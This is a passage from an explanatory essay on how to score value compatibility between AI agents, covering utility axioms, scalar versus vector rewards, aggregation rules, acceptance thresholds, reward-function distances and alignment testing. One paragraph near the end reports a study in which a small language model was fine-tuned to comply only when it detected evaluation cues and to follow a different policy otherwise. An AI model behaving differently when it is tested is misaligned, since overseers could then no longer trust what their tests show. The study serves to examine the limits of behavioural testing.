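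Raz also argues that some refusals to compare are part of what it means to hold a value. Someone offered money to leave their spouse for a month is usually indignant. Raz thinks this is because people in such a relationship don't regard companionship and money as exchangeable, not because companionship is worth more than the sum offered. Chang objects that this seems to make incommensurability depend on taking part in a social convention. Whichever of them is right, a developer with five weights to fill in would struggle to capture the values of a lawyer who treats a client's secrets the same way.

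### Limits that no finite weight expresses

An absolute limit, such as Mnemom's sample ban on sharing credentials, raises a different problem from incommensurable options, which have no ranking. A principal with an absolute limit does rank the options, and puts everything that crosses the limit at the bottom. The philosopher James Griffin calls this "trumping", meaning that any amount of one value counts for more than any amount of another.

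Finite weights can't make one value always trump another once risk is involved. Suppose an agent has a weight of 0.99 on protecting credentials and 0.01 on speed, and it finds a shortcut that gives the best possible speed but has a 1 in 200 chance of leaking the credentials. The expected loss is 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.00495 and the gain is 0.01, so the agent takes the shortcut. With a weight of 0.999 on credentials, it would refuse this shortcut but still take one with a 1 in 2,000 chance of a leak. Only a weight of 1 would make it refuse every such shortcut, and that leaves no weight for the other values.

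If the agent knows for certain whether each option leaks the credentials, any weight above 0.5 on protecting them is enough, because the other values can't outweigh it even when they all favour the leak. That weight may not be enough when a leak is uncertain or partial, and most real decisions involve uncertainty or partial breaches.

A rule that allowed no risk would be useless, because an agent that refused every action with any chance of leaking a password could never log in to anything. Developers therefore forbid particular acts, such as sending credentials to another agent, or cap the risk at some level. They can use either rule alongside a set of weights, but can't express it as one of the weights.

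### The case for a single number

Utility theory offers a much stronger defence of single numbers than these problems suggest. Its central result, the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem of 1944, concerns an agent choosing between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability for each. As *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states it, an agent's preferences match the expected value of a single utility number if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Two of them are that the agent can rank any two lotteries and that its rankings never run in a circle. The other two concern how it treats probabilities:

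- Independence: if the agent prefers one outcome to another, it keeps that preference when both come with the same chance of some third outcome instead.
- Continuity: if the agent ranks three outcomes from best to worst, there is some gamble between the best and the worst that it finds exactly as good as the middle one.

If an agent satisfies all four, a single number for each outcome keeps everything that affects its choices, however many values went into the number. A, B and C satisfy all four because each picks the option with the highest weighted total.

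The same idea is central to reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by giving it a number, the reward, after each step. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed that maximising the expected sum of these rewards can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, goes further and suggests that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and all its associated abilities. The paper accepts that agents can have several objectives, but argues that one number can represent a weighted combination of them.

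Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that agents should keep a separate reward for each objective. One of their arguments is that weighted sums can never select certain compromises. Suppose one plan scores 1 on speed and 0 on privacy, a second scores 0 on speed and 1 on privacy, and a compromise scores 0.45 on both. If the two weights sum to 1, the larger is at least 0.5, so one of the extreme plans always beats the compromise's total of 0.45. A principal who wants to avoid a complete failure on either value would choose the compromise. But this argument is against weighted sums, not single numbers in general. If a plan's utility is its lower score, the compromise gets 0.45 and the others get 0.

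Their second argument does apply to every single number. No scalar can represent a lexicographic ordering, in which one objective has strict priority and the next only breaks ties. This is the same as trumping, and it violates continuity. Their third argument is practical. An agent that tracks its objectives separately can adapt almost at once when the priorities change, whereas one that has only seen the total has to learn again. Similarly, if a developer records only "0.80" for A and B, and A's principal later cares more about privacy, the developer needs the original weights to work out what has changed.

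*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out the conditions under which Sutton's claim holds. The four axioms guarantee a utility number for a whole history of events. A reward that depends only on the latest step needs a fifth axiom, under which a step may shrink the difference between two possible futures by some factor but can't reverse it. For example, suppose an agent wants to keep the second copy of a file if the first is gone, and to delete it as clutter if the first still exists. What happened in the first step reverses its preference in the second, so a reward can express the agent's preferences only if it also depends on a record of the first step. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) similarly concludes that adding up rewards is enough only for preferences that satisfy a further additivity axiom, and that other preferences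 may also need a multiplier at each step.

Bowling and colleagues concede that a list of rewards can express more goals than a single reward can, but they point out that the extra goals all violate at least one of the axioms. They illustrate this with an agent that maximises one reward while keeping another above a minimum. The same thing happens with an agent that has to save as much time as possible while exposing no more than five customer records on average:

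| Plan | Hours saved | Records exposed | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Q | 6 | 10 | No |
| Even chance of P or doing nothing | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Even chance of Q or doing nothing | 3 | 5 on average | Yes |

The agent prefers P to Q, because Q breaks the rule. When each plan comes with an even chance of doing nothing, it prefers Q, because both plans are then within the rule and Q saves more time. This violates independence. It also looks like a mistake in the rule, since tossing a coin first doesn't make exposing ten records more acceptable. A principal who objects to exposing more than five records at once should apply the limit to each occasion, which would rule out Q in both cases. That version still violates continuity if no amount of time saved can justify any risk of crossing the limit.

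The disagreement is over whether a principal who breaks an axiom is confused or has a legitimate goal that the axioms exclude. Circular preferences are hard to defend. Completeness, the requirement to rank any two lotteries, is much more open to doubt because it assumes that no values are incommensurable. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this point about rewards and recommends being open to other ways of describing an agent's goals. A developer can use the axioms as a checklist. If the principal can rank all the relevant options and will accept a small enough risk of even the worst one, one number for each outcome is adequate.

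### From one agent's utility to a relation between two

Even if Silver and colleagues are right about every agent, one number may not be enough to describe how two agents relate. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome for one agent, and two agents with different functions can agree about some outcomes and disagree about others. A, B and C each satisfy the axioms, but their conflicts depend on which choice they face.

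The theorem also does not fix the scale of each agent's utility function, so two utility functions, like two sets of weights, have no common unit for adding up the agents' gains and losses.

Utility theory does support a different number, A's expected utility from working with a given partner on a particular job. For A, choosing a partner is like choosing a lottery, because each partner makes some outcomes more likely and others less likely. If A satisfies the axioms, it can rank its possible partners by expected utility. Suppose half the decisions in the job have the form of choice one, half have the form of choice two, and the partner makes them all. A's expected loss is 0.15 with B and 0.05 with C, so A should choose C. If A makes all the decisions instead, B's expected loss is 0.05.

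This number is a much better answer to the practical question than the overlap score, but it measures only one agent's value to another in one kind of job. It changes if the mix of decisions changes or the partner controls fewer of them. Each side also needs its own number, here 0.15 for A and 0.05 for B. Averaging them to 0.10 would treat a unit of loss as equally important to both principals and hide that A is taking most of the risk.

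The relation between agents becomes even more complicated when each agent keeps several objectives. A game with a finite number of players and options always has at least one Nash equilibrium if every outcome is worth one number to each player. Vamplew and colleagues cite work showing that an equilibrium may not exist when the payoffs are lists of numbers. Agents forming coalitions may also find no stable arrangement, even if everyone knows how everyone else weighs the objectives. Vamplew and colleagues use these results to argue that problems with several objectives are fundamentally different from problems with one. The results also give developers a reason to reduce each agent's own values to one number when the principal's preferences allow it, because it is then easier to predict what outcome the agents will settle on.

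### One conflict in a group

Averaging over a group can make a conflict almost invisible. In May 2026, a showcase on Mnemom's website had four agents, and therefore six pairs. One pair had a declared conflict, which lowered its coherence score to 0.88. If the other five pairs scored 1.00, each agent in the conflict averaged 0.96 over its three pairs, and the group averaged 0.98. These higher averages don't make the two agents any more compatible. In a group of 50 agents with only that conflict, the average over all 1,225 pairs would be 0.9999. Adding uncontested values to a list obscures a conflict within a single pair in the same way.

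Mnemom evidently sees the problem, because the showcase advises readers to act on "the vector, not a percentage", meaning the separate results behind the summary figure. Its software may support this. Mnemom's README lists a value_alignment field next to the score and the verdict in the result of a coherence check, but doesn't explain what the field contains.

The company's rating for whole teams nevertheless ends in one figure. Garden, in *Building Trust Systems for AI Agent Teams*, an announcement for Mnemom, describes a score from 0 to 1,000 for teams of 2 to 50 agents. It has five components:

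| Component | Weight | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Team coherence history | 35% | Consistently good alignment within the team |
| Member quality | 25% | Good individual ratings, with weak members counting extra |
| Operational record | 20% | A history of assessments that found low risk |
| Structural stability | 10% | Few changes of membership |
| Assessment density | 10% | Frequent assessments |

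Garden argues that a team's score shouldn't be the average of its members' scores, since five excellent agents that coordinate badly are worse than five good ones that coordinate well. It therefore gives coherence the largest weight. But if the components simply add up in proportion to their weights, a team with no coherence could still score 650 out of 1,000 by being perfect in every other respect. If the conflict in the showcase lowered the coherence component by 2 percent, the team would lose 7 points. A newly formed team could make up for that by being assessed more often, even if the conflict remained.

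Mnemom is only partly compensatory. Because it gives weak members extra weight, a strong member can't fully offset a weak one. It can also derive an alignment card for the team from the members' cards, and the team's card forbids every action that any member's card forbids, even if all the others permit it.

### Vetoes, minimums and geometric means

The team card's rule is a veto, which is the obvious way to represent an absolute limit. Vetoes are also immune to padding, because nine agreements can't cancel one conflict. They work best on acts that an outsider can recognise, like sharing credentials, and less well on differences between weights.

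Suppose A's developer rejects any partner whose weight on any value differs from A's by more than 0.15. B fails on speed and reversibility, and C passes. That is the right result for choice one. But in a job consisting only of decisions like choice two, the rule excludes B, which would always agree with A, and admits C, which never would. The developer would have to limit the veto on each value to tasks where that value matters. Applying the veto in only one direction would also help, so that the rule doesn't exclude a partner for being more cautious than A.

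Each added veto also leaves fewer possible partners. If each of ten vetoes excludes a tenth of them, independently of the others, only 35 percent remain. In a team, if one member's card forbids sending email to outsiders and another's forbids paid services, nobody in the team may do either, even in a task where neither ban has a purpose. Measurement errors accumulate in the same way. If they make 1 in 20 comparisons look like a serious conflict, a list of five values wrongly excludes 23 percent of well-matched partners, and a list of 20 excludes 64 percent.

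A softer rule takes the lowest result as the score. To compare the rules on the example, let agreement on each value be 1 minus the difference between the two agents' weights. B's agreement with A is then 0.80 on speed and reversibility and 1.00 on the rest, while C's is 1.00 on transparency and 0.90 on the rest.

| Rule | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.920 | 0.920 |
| Geometric mean | 0.915 | 0.919 |
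| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Veto on any difference above 0.15 | Rejected | Accepted |

The minimum separates B from C, which the average can't do. Like a veto, it can't rise when a developer adds uncontested values. But it ignores everything except the worst value, so a partner with one difference of 0.20 gets the same score as a partner with four such differences. It is also sensitive to errors, since the lowest of several uncertain figures often has the largest error. And like the other indices Edwards faulted, the number alone doesn't show which value differs or in which direction.

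The geometric mean lies between the average and the minimum. We calculate it by multiplying *n* results together and taking the *n*th root. The United Nations Development Programme adopted it in 2010 for the Human Development Index, which combines a country's results for health, education and income, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Before that, the index was a simple average, so a high income could fully make up for poor schooling. A country with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 averages 0.70, the same as a country with 0.7 on all three. With the geometric mean, the first country drops to 0.62 and the second stays at 0.70.

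This penalty for uneven results depends heavily on the scale. In the table above, the geometric mean barely distinguishes B from C because all the results are close to 1. The same happens with groups. Raxion's *CoherenceScore Is Now Running Code*, a post from a small software project, says its score uses the geometric mean of pairwise similarities because it punishes outliers. But for the showcase's six pairs, the geometric mean is 0.979 and the ordinary average is 0.980. If the conflicting pair scored 0.10 instead of 0.88, the geometric mean would fall to 0.68 and the average only to 0.85. A developer who wants the geometric mean to expose conflicts therefore has to give them scores close to 0.

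A single result of 0 makes the whole score 0, so it acts as a veto. Above 0, higher results elsewhere can make up for a low one, at a rate that depends on the results themselves. For the country with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, a small gain on the weakest result is worth three times as much as an equal gain on either of the others. Anyone who uses the rule accepts these rates, whether or not they match what the principal wants.

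### Comparing partners without a total

Outranking methods compare options in pairs instead of giving each one a total score. Bernard Roy began developing them in France in the 1960s for choices where he thought good results shouldn't simply cancel bad ones. For each pair, the method adds up the weights of all the values on which the first option is at least as good as the second. If this sum is high enough, and the first option isn't drastically worse on any value, it outranks the second.

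We can compare B and C as partners for A in this way, using A's weights and counting a smaller difference from A as better. B does at least as well as C on cost, privacy and transparency, which carry 0.15 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.60 of A's weight. C does at least as well as B on speed, reversibility and transparency, which carry 0.05 + 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.60. If the required sum is 0.60, each outranks the other, and they count as equivalent. If it is 0.65, neither outranks the other, and they count as incomparable. An overlap score can only show a tie here. The outranking method can distinguish two partners that are about equally good from two that have quite different strengths, but the result depends on the required sum, which the developer has to choose.

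Outranking can also produce circular rankings. Suppose three partners rank 1, 2 and 3 on the first of three equally weighted values, 2, 3 and 1 on the second, and 3, 1 and 2 on the third. The first partner beats the second on two of the three values, the second beats the third on two, and the third beats the first on two, so software that needs a single best partner won't find one. Outranking also compares options with each other, so to judge one partner on its own, a developer has to describe a barely acceptable partner and check whether the candidate outranks it.

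Keeping the separate results, with a range for each, loses the least information. Between A and B, the differences in weight are +0.20 for speed, −0.20 for reversibility and 0 for the other three values. Between A and C, they are +0.10 each for speed and cost, −0.10 each for privacy and reversibility, and 0 for transparency. Anyone who knows that the task involves irreversible steps can see that B is the greater risk.

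A developer can use the ranges to tell which of these conflicts to rely on. Suppose each weight could be off by 0.04 in either direction. An agent's preference in choice one is the difference between two weights, so it could be off by up to 0.08. A still prefers the reversible option, by between 0.22 and 0.38, and B still prefers the fast one, by between 0.02 and 0.18. If each weight could be off by 0.06, B's preference could be anywhere from 0.22 in favor of the fast option to 0.02 in favor of the reversible one. The conflict is then likely but not certain, and running a few test cases would be more useful than calculating the score to another decimal place.

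Ranges can also represent incommensurability, as in the hospital example, but a developer should keep this use separate from ranges that represent error, because more measurement narrows a range that comes from error but not one that comes from a principal who accepts several rates of exchange.

The main drawback of a vector is that someone has to interpret it. A person can't do this for all 4,950 pairs in a group of 100 agents, but software can do much of it if a developer writes a rule for each kind of task in advance. For a job with irreversible steps, the software could check the partner's forbidden acts first, then calculate A's expected loss over the decisions in the job, using the least favourable weights within the ranges. It would refer the pair to a person only if the answer depended on which weights within the ranges were correct. The result is still a number, but it applies to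 a particular job and agent, and the vector remains available when the job changes.

A vector also doesn't always rank the options, and an agent that may choose either of two unranked options can end up worse off after a series of permissible choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with a version of Raz's example. Someone chooses music over law, later switches to a slightly worse legal career, and then to a slightly worse musical one. Each switch is permissible because neither career is better than the other, but the person ends up with a worse musical career than their first. They might even pay to get the first one back. Two agents that keep switching between a more private supplier and a more transparent one could lose in the same way, paying a cancellation fee each time.

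According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome answers that choosing law over music also means choosing it over any worse career in music, so a person who stands by that choice has no reason to switch to one later. They may change their mind, but then they have to disown the earlier decision. Software can follow the same rule if it records each choice between unranked options, including the option it rejected. It should then refuse to switch to anything worse than the rejected option unless one of the principals has withdrawn the original decision.

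## Setting an acceptance threshold

Whichever rule combines the comparisons, a developer has to decide how good the resulting score must be before two agents may work together. Software for AI agents already uses several such cut-offs, but none of them is for value compatibility.

### Cut-offs in agent software

AAP adds a warning when its similarity score, which compares an agent's conduct with its own card, falls below 0.50. Mnemom lists a document called "Calibration" on how it derived its verification thresholds, so the 0.50 threshold may well be based on data. But a developer can't apply it to the coherence score, because that score compares two agents' cards.

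One protocol for agents that share memories sets cut-offs at 0.25 and 0.50 on a measure it calls drift. Each agent keeps two lists of numbers describing its current internal state. To get the drift between two agents, the software calculates the cosine similarity of each pair of matching lists, subtracts each result from 1, and averages the two. If drift is at most 0.25, an agent blends a good deal of its peer's state into its own. It blends in less between 0.25 and 0.50, and nothing above that. The protocol sets both cut-offs as defaults and gives no reason for them. Drift reflects whether two agents are thinking about similar things, so agents new to each other usually start above 0.8, whatever their values. The cut-offs would also be useless for value profiles. The cosines between A, B and C range from 0.83 to 0.92, so every pair would have a drift of 0.17 or less and count as aligned,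 even B and C, whose profiles have opposite shapes.

Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), a draft specification, rates an agent's trustworthiness from 0 to 1,000. Policy compliance and security each count for 25 percent, output quality for 20 percent, and resource use and behaviour towards other agents for 15 percent each. Cut-offs at 300, 500, 700 and 900 divide agents into five tiers. By default, a partner needs at least 700, so newly registered agents, which start at 500, fail at first. The sections that define the scale and the tiers don't explain any of these numbers. None of the five components compares one agent's priorities with another's. If the components are added together, an agent with no points for its behaviour towards others could still reach 850.

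### Conventional cut-offs in psychology

A cut-off can stay in use for decades without a good reason. *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria* (Lance, Butts and Michels, 2006) traces four cut-offs that organisational researchers routinely use back to the works they cite as sources.

The best-known rule is that a measure is reliable enough at 0.70, regardless of its use, on a scale where 1 means no measurement error. Researchers attribute this rule to a 1978 textbook by Jum Nunnally, but he accepted 0.70 only for the early stages of research, where a rough instrument saves time. He recommended 0.80 for basic research, and at least 0.90, preferably 0.95, when important decisions depend on someone's exact score.

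The other three have similar histories. Researchers treat 0.70 as enough agreement within a group to justify averaging its members' answers, and often credit a 1984 article that doesn't mention the number. Lance and colleagues found two more likely sources, a personal communication from 1987 and a book chapter that nobody seemed to cite. Another rule is that a statistical model fits well if it scores above 0.90. Its supposed source said only that models below 0.90 could usually be improved substantially, and only two of the 32 articles that cited it in connection with the cut-off reported it accurately. The last rule sets how many underlying factors to keep when analysing measurements. It remained the default in major statistics packages even as simulations showed that it tends to keep too many.

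Defaults in agent software could spread in the same way. A developer who installs a package with a threshold of 0.70 will probably leave it there, and others may later cite the package to justify the number. Baguley, writing about rules of thumb in statistics, says such "magic" numbers are occasionally useful but always wrong. A better threshold would be based on an argument about what happens once the agents start work.

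### The cost of each kind of error

A developer can derive a threshold from the cost of mistakes. Let *G* be A's gain from a partner with whom the work goes well, *H* the harm from a partner with whom it ends in serious conflict, and *p* the probability of that conflict. Turning the partner away gains and loses nothing. Accepting is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pH* on average, which is above zero only if

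*p* < *G*/(*G* + *H*).

If *G* is 1 and *H* is 20, the limit is 1/21, or 4.8 percent.

This is a limit on a probability, but a compatibility score isn't a probability. A score of 0.80 doesn't mean a pair has an 80 percent chance of working well. To convert scores into probabilities, a developer needs records of how often pairs with each score came into conflict, which a validation study would provide.

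Suppose such a study covers 1,000 pairs, and 5 percent of them are harmful. A threshold of 0.80 rejects 90 percent of the harmful pairs and 20 percent of the harmless ones:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 5 | 760 | 765 |
| Rejected | 45 | 190 | 235 |

Only 5 of the 765 accepted pairs, or 0.7 percent, are harmful. But 190 of the 235 rejected pairs, or 81 percent, would have worked well together. Harmless pairs outnumber harmful ones 19 to 1, so even a modest false alarm rate produces many wrongful rejections. A rejection therefore doesn't mean that a developer's agent is probably harmful.

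The threshold is still worth having. It gives a total of 760 − 100 = 660, compared with 950 − (50 × 20) = −50 for accepting every pair and 0 for rejecting every pair. Rejecting the 235 pairs as a group is also right, because 19 percent of them are harmful, which is above the limit of 4.8 percent.

Whether 0.80 is the best place for the threshold depends on the pairs close to it. The same 1,000 pairs might divide up like this:

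| Score | Pairs | Harmful | Share harmful | Value of accepting them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or above | 400 | 1 | 0.3% | 379 |
| 0.80 to 0.89 | 365 | 4 | 1.1% | 281 |
| 0.70 to 0.79 | 125 | 5 | 4.0% | 20 |
| Below 0.70 | 110 | 40 | 36.4% | −730 |

Among pairs scoring between 0.70 and 0.79, the share that is harmful is just under 4.8 percent, the limit above which the developer should reject them, so the developer would gain a little by lowering the threshold to 0.70. But that estimate is based on only five harmful pairs, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 9 percent. Even a study of 1,000 pairs may therefore be too small to place a threshold precisely.

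*G* and *H* are A's figures, and B's developer needs a separate pair. If a conflict would do B very little harm, B's developer might accept a partnership that A's developer should refuse, so the joint task should start only if both developers accept. Neither calculation includes harm to outsiders unless a developer adds it to *H*.

### A bound on the loss

A developer with no record of past conflicts can still limit how much A could lose when B makes a decision. The limit of 0.40 for a partner with an overlap score of 0.80 follows from a general rule.

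Let *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ be the two agents' weights on value *i*. B chooses an option that scores *x*ᵢ on that value, and the option A would have liked best scores *y*ᵢ. A's loss is then

Σ*a*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ).

By B's weights, A's favourite is no better than B's own choice:

Σ*b*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ) ≤ 0.

Subtracting a number that is zero or negative can't make the loss smaller, so

loss ≤ Σ(*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)(*y*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ).

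No option can beat another by more than 1 point on any value, so

loss ≤ Σ|*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ| = 2(1 − overlap score).

A developer can choose the largest acceptable loss and calculate the threshold from it. A bound of 0.20 requires an overlap of 0.90, and a bound of 0.10 requires 0.95. At an overlap of 0.50 or below, the bound is 1 or more, which guarantees nothing because A cannot lose more than 1 on a single decision.

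This threshold follows from a proof, unlike a conventional cut-off. The proof assumes that both agents add up their values, that they score outcomes on the same scales, that B picks the best option by its own weights, and that the measured weights are correct. Small measurement errors weaken the guarantee considerably. Suppose each of the five weights in both profiles could be off by 0.02. Because the weights in each profile must still add up to 1, the errors can add at most 0.16 to the sum of the differences. A measured overlap of 0.95 then guarantees a loss of at most 0.26 instead of 0.10. Even a perfect score of 1.00 guarantees only that the loss is at most 0.16, so no score can justify a limit of 0.10.

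Because the bound covers every conceivable decision, a developer can tighten it by restricting which decisions the partner makes. If the options never differ by more than 0.25 on any value, the bound shrinks to a quarter of its size, and an overlap of 0.80 keeps the loss within 0.10. However, the bound applies to each decision separately, so A's total loss over ten decisions could reach ten times the bound.

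### Distances between reward functions

Adding up one decision at a time doesn't work well for an agent whose early choices affect its later options. For such agents, reinforcement learning researchers have looked for a distance between reward functions that puts an upper limit on regret, the loss over a whole course of action.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues proposed a distance between reward functions, called EPIC, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). EPIC first removes potential shaping, which gives an agent a bonus for reaching a state and takes it back when the agent leaves. This shaping changes the rewards but not which course of action is best. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two remaining sets of rewards over a sample of possible moves, and converts it into the distance √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions, 0.71 for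 uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

If A's reward function is *R*ₐ and B acts on its own reward function instead, A's loss is at most

16*K* × ‖*R*ₐ‖ × distance / (1 − γ).

Here ‖*R*ₐ‖ is the overall size of A's rewards. The discount factor γ is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps with each step of delay. *K* is at least 1, and it's larger if the sample of moves under-represents the moves the agents would actually make.

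The bound is too loose to supply a practical threshold, although it shrinks to zero as the distance does. Suppose γ is 0.95 and every reward is either 1 or −1. The total discounted reward then lies between −20 and 20, so A can't lose more than 40. The bound is 320 times the distance when *K* is 1, and more when *K* is larger. Even when *K* is 1, the bound is below 40 only if the distance is below 0.125, which requires a correlation above about 0.97. In a world with only 32 states and 4 actions, *K* can be as high as 4,096 for a sample that covers all moves equally.

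EPIC has other limits as a test of compatibility. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that it evaluates learned reward functions on moves unlike those in their training data, where the functions are inaccurate. The distance also ignores the scale of the rewards, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains, so two agents can be at distance 0 even if one has a hundred times as much at stake. A large EPIC distance also doesn't prove that a conflict will cause a large loss. Gleave and colleagues give the example of an environment where the next state is random whatever the agent does, so no choice can cause a loss, however far apart the reward functions are.

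In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) measure the loss as a share of the gap between the best and worst results an agent can achieve, and prove that EPIC gives no bound on this share. Their own family of distances, also called STARC, takes the environment into account and gives both upper and lower bounds, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. To set a threshold, however, a developer needs the values of the constants in these bounds for the environment in question. In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small, randomly generated environments, the correlation with actual loss was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC. It was only 0.052 for a variant of EPIC that used different measures of the rewards' size and difference.

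Estimates from samples can make a fixed threshold misleading. In a simulated reaching task, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward function with an equivalent one that differed only by potential shaping. The true distance was 0, but the estimate was about 0.90. The estimates for a reward with a second target, a random reward and the exact opposite were 1.26, 1.38 and 1.71. The four estimates were in the right order, so a developer could use them to choose the closest partner, but a threshold of 0.50 would have rejected a partner with equivalent goals. A distance can also be hard to interpret without knowing what is typical. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), almost all reward functions are close to 0.5 apart on the STARC distance it uses. One would therefore expect a distance of about 0.5 between unrelated goals, so that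 result doesn't mean two agents are half compatible.

A low average error guarantees even less than a low distance. Suppose an agent chooses among 1,000 plans and has learned the true value of 999 of them, the best of which is worth 0.9. It gives the remaining plan a score of 1, although that plan is worth nothing. Its average error is 0.001, but it picks the worthless plan and loses 0.9. The general reason, according to Skalse and colleagues, is that a test set covers a particular range of cases, and optimising a learned reward function takes the agent outside it. Fluri, Lang and colleagues study this problem in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions: Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret* (2024). A developer who tests a profile on ordinary decisions should therefore not treat 99.9 percent accuracy as a limit on the loss.

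All these distances describe what happens when one agent acts on one reward function instead of another. In a joint task, two agents act at the same time and respond to each other. Skalse and colleagues leave this setting to future work.

### Expert judgement and test cases

Examiners face a similar problem when they decide how many correct answers a candidate needs to pass a medical licensing exam. The American testing specialist William Angoff described a common solution in 1971. Each judge imagines a barely competent candidate and estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The sum of a judge's estimates is that judge's pass mark, and the average of the judges' pass marks is the pass mark for the exam. In many later versions, the judges discuss their initial estimates or look at real candidates' results before making their final estimates.

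For A, the judges could be people who know what its principal can tolerate, and the questions could be ten test cases. Suppose a judge thinks a barely acceptable partner would have a 0.95 probability of handling each of four easy cases correctly, 0.80 for each of four harder ones, and 0.60 for each of the last two. The judge's pass mark is 3.8 + 3.2 + 1.2 = 8.2, so a partner needs to handle at least nine of the ten cases correctly.

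With this method, the judges have to explain what "good enough" means in terms of particular decisions. But few people know borderline agents as well as examiners usually know borderline students, so the judges' estimates may be little better than guesses. The pass mark also lets a partner make up for one failure with nine successes, even if the failure is leaking a password, so a failure that serious should disqualify the partner whatever its score.

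*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) includes the acceptable loss in its definition of passing. A robot is ε-value aligned with a person if, from every possible starting state, its behaviour comes within ε of the best possible result by the person's values. The tester also decides how often a robot outside this limit may pass and how often one inside it may fail, then looks for the shortest test that respects both rates. Brown and colleagues compare the result to a driving test and mention in a footnote that it might also show whether two robots can work together.

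Their basic method turns the person's preferences into conditions on the robot's weights. For A, choice one requires a partner to weight reversibility above speed, and choice two requires it to weight privacy above cost. B fails the question about reversibility and passes the one about privacy, and C does the reverse. If the joint task involves only these two kinds of decision, the two questions are enough to judge a partner without an overlap score, and the answers also show which decisions A should keep for itself. In larger tasks, many conditions are redundant, and a program can remove them to shorten the test.

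In a driving simulation, Brown and colleagues used a program with known values in place of a person. The best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. A pilot study with real people's preferences reached 72 percent accuracy. A test that accurate could still be useful. If its error rate were the same for harmless and harmful pairs, it would accept 684 harmless pairs and 14 harmful ones out of the 1,000, for a total of 684 − 280 = 404. That is less than the 660 from the threshold in the example, but far better than accepting or rejecting every pair.

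The strongest guarantees hold only if the robot acts consistently on its values and describes the world in the same terms as the tester. They also don't hold if the tester can only ask what the robot would do in a given state, because the robot could act differently the next time. One of the simpler methods for choosing which states to ask about needed its own threshold and worked well only after careful tuning.

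*Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025), a survey, notes that tests of agents often closely resemble the question sets used for language models, and calls for adding simulated scenarios and tasks with value constraints. Such tests could better resemble the agent's actual work, but the tester would still have to decide how many cases are enough. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, 2022) offers one way to decide. A robot learning from a person's demonstrations calculates a high-confidence bound on its loss, as measured by that person's values, and stops asking for demonstrations once the bound is low enough. In a user study, robots reached the performance users wanted without too many demonstrations.

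A developer could likewise keep testing a partner until the results rule out too high a risk. If the test cases are a random sample of the real work, the developer needs 62 in a row without a harmful outcome to be 95 percent confident that the chance of one is below 4.8 percent. Ten harmless cases in a row would be weak evidence, since a partner that causes harm in a tenth of its cases has a 35 percent chance of producing such a run.

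Adding test cases doesn't help if an agent with the wrong values would still act correctly in all of them. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who ranks three states from best to worst, and an agent that has learned to prefer the best state but ranks the other two in the wrong order. The agent goes to the best state in every test, but if that state later becomes unreachable, it goes to the worst one.

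An agent might also behave differently when it detects a test. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves that if an agent can do this, passing a finite test shows only that it is one of the agents that would pass, some of which may behave differently elsewhere. To demonstrate this, he fine-tuned a small language model to comply perfectly when the prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation and to follow a different policy when it did not. Santos-Grueiro does not dismiss behavioural tests, which can still expose failures and limit the risk under conditions like those tested. Meeting a threshold based on such tests should not be taken to show more than that.

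### Stakes, reversibility and human review

The error-cost rule gives a different threshold for each kind of task, because *G* and *H* change with the job:

| Harm from a conflict (*H*), with *G* = 1 | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33% |
| 20 | 4.8% |
| 200 | 0.5% |

If *H* falls to 2, the developer in the example should accept the 235 pairs that the threshold of 0.80 rejects, since only 19 percent of that group are harmful. If *H* is 200, the developer should reject the pairs that score between 0.80 and 0.89, because 1.1 percent of them are harmful. A package with one threshold for all tasks will be too strict for some and too lax for others. For much the same reason, Nunnally set higher reliability standards for more important decisions.

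Reversibility lowers *H*. Suppose that wrongly deleting a set of customer files does 20 units of harm to A's principal, but archiving the files for a month first lets someone undo nine mistakes out of ten, with only 1 unit of harm each. The expected harm falls to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9, and the acceptable probability of conflict rises from 4.8 to 26 percent. A backup could therefore make far more partners acceptable than a better formula would. It works only if somebody notices the mistake in time, so developers shouldn't count a step as reversible just because a recovery command exists.

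A single threshold also treats a pair just below it very differently from a pair just above. A middle band, in which a person reviews the pair, avoids this. Suppose a review costs *c* and always reaches the right answer. Reviewing is better than accepting if *pH* > *c*, since the review prevents that expected harm. It is better than rejecting if (1 − *p*)*G* > *c*, since it recovers that expected gain. The band therefore runs from

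*p* = *c*/*H* to *p* = 1 − *c*/*G*.

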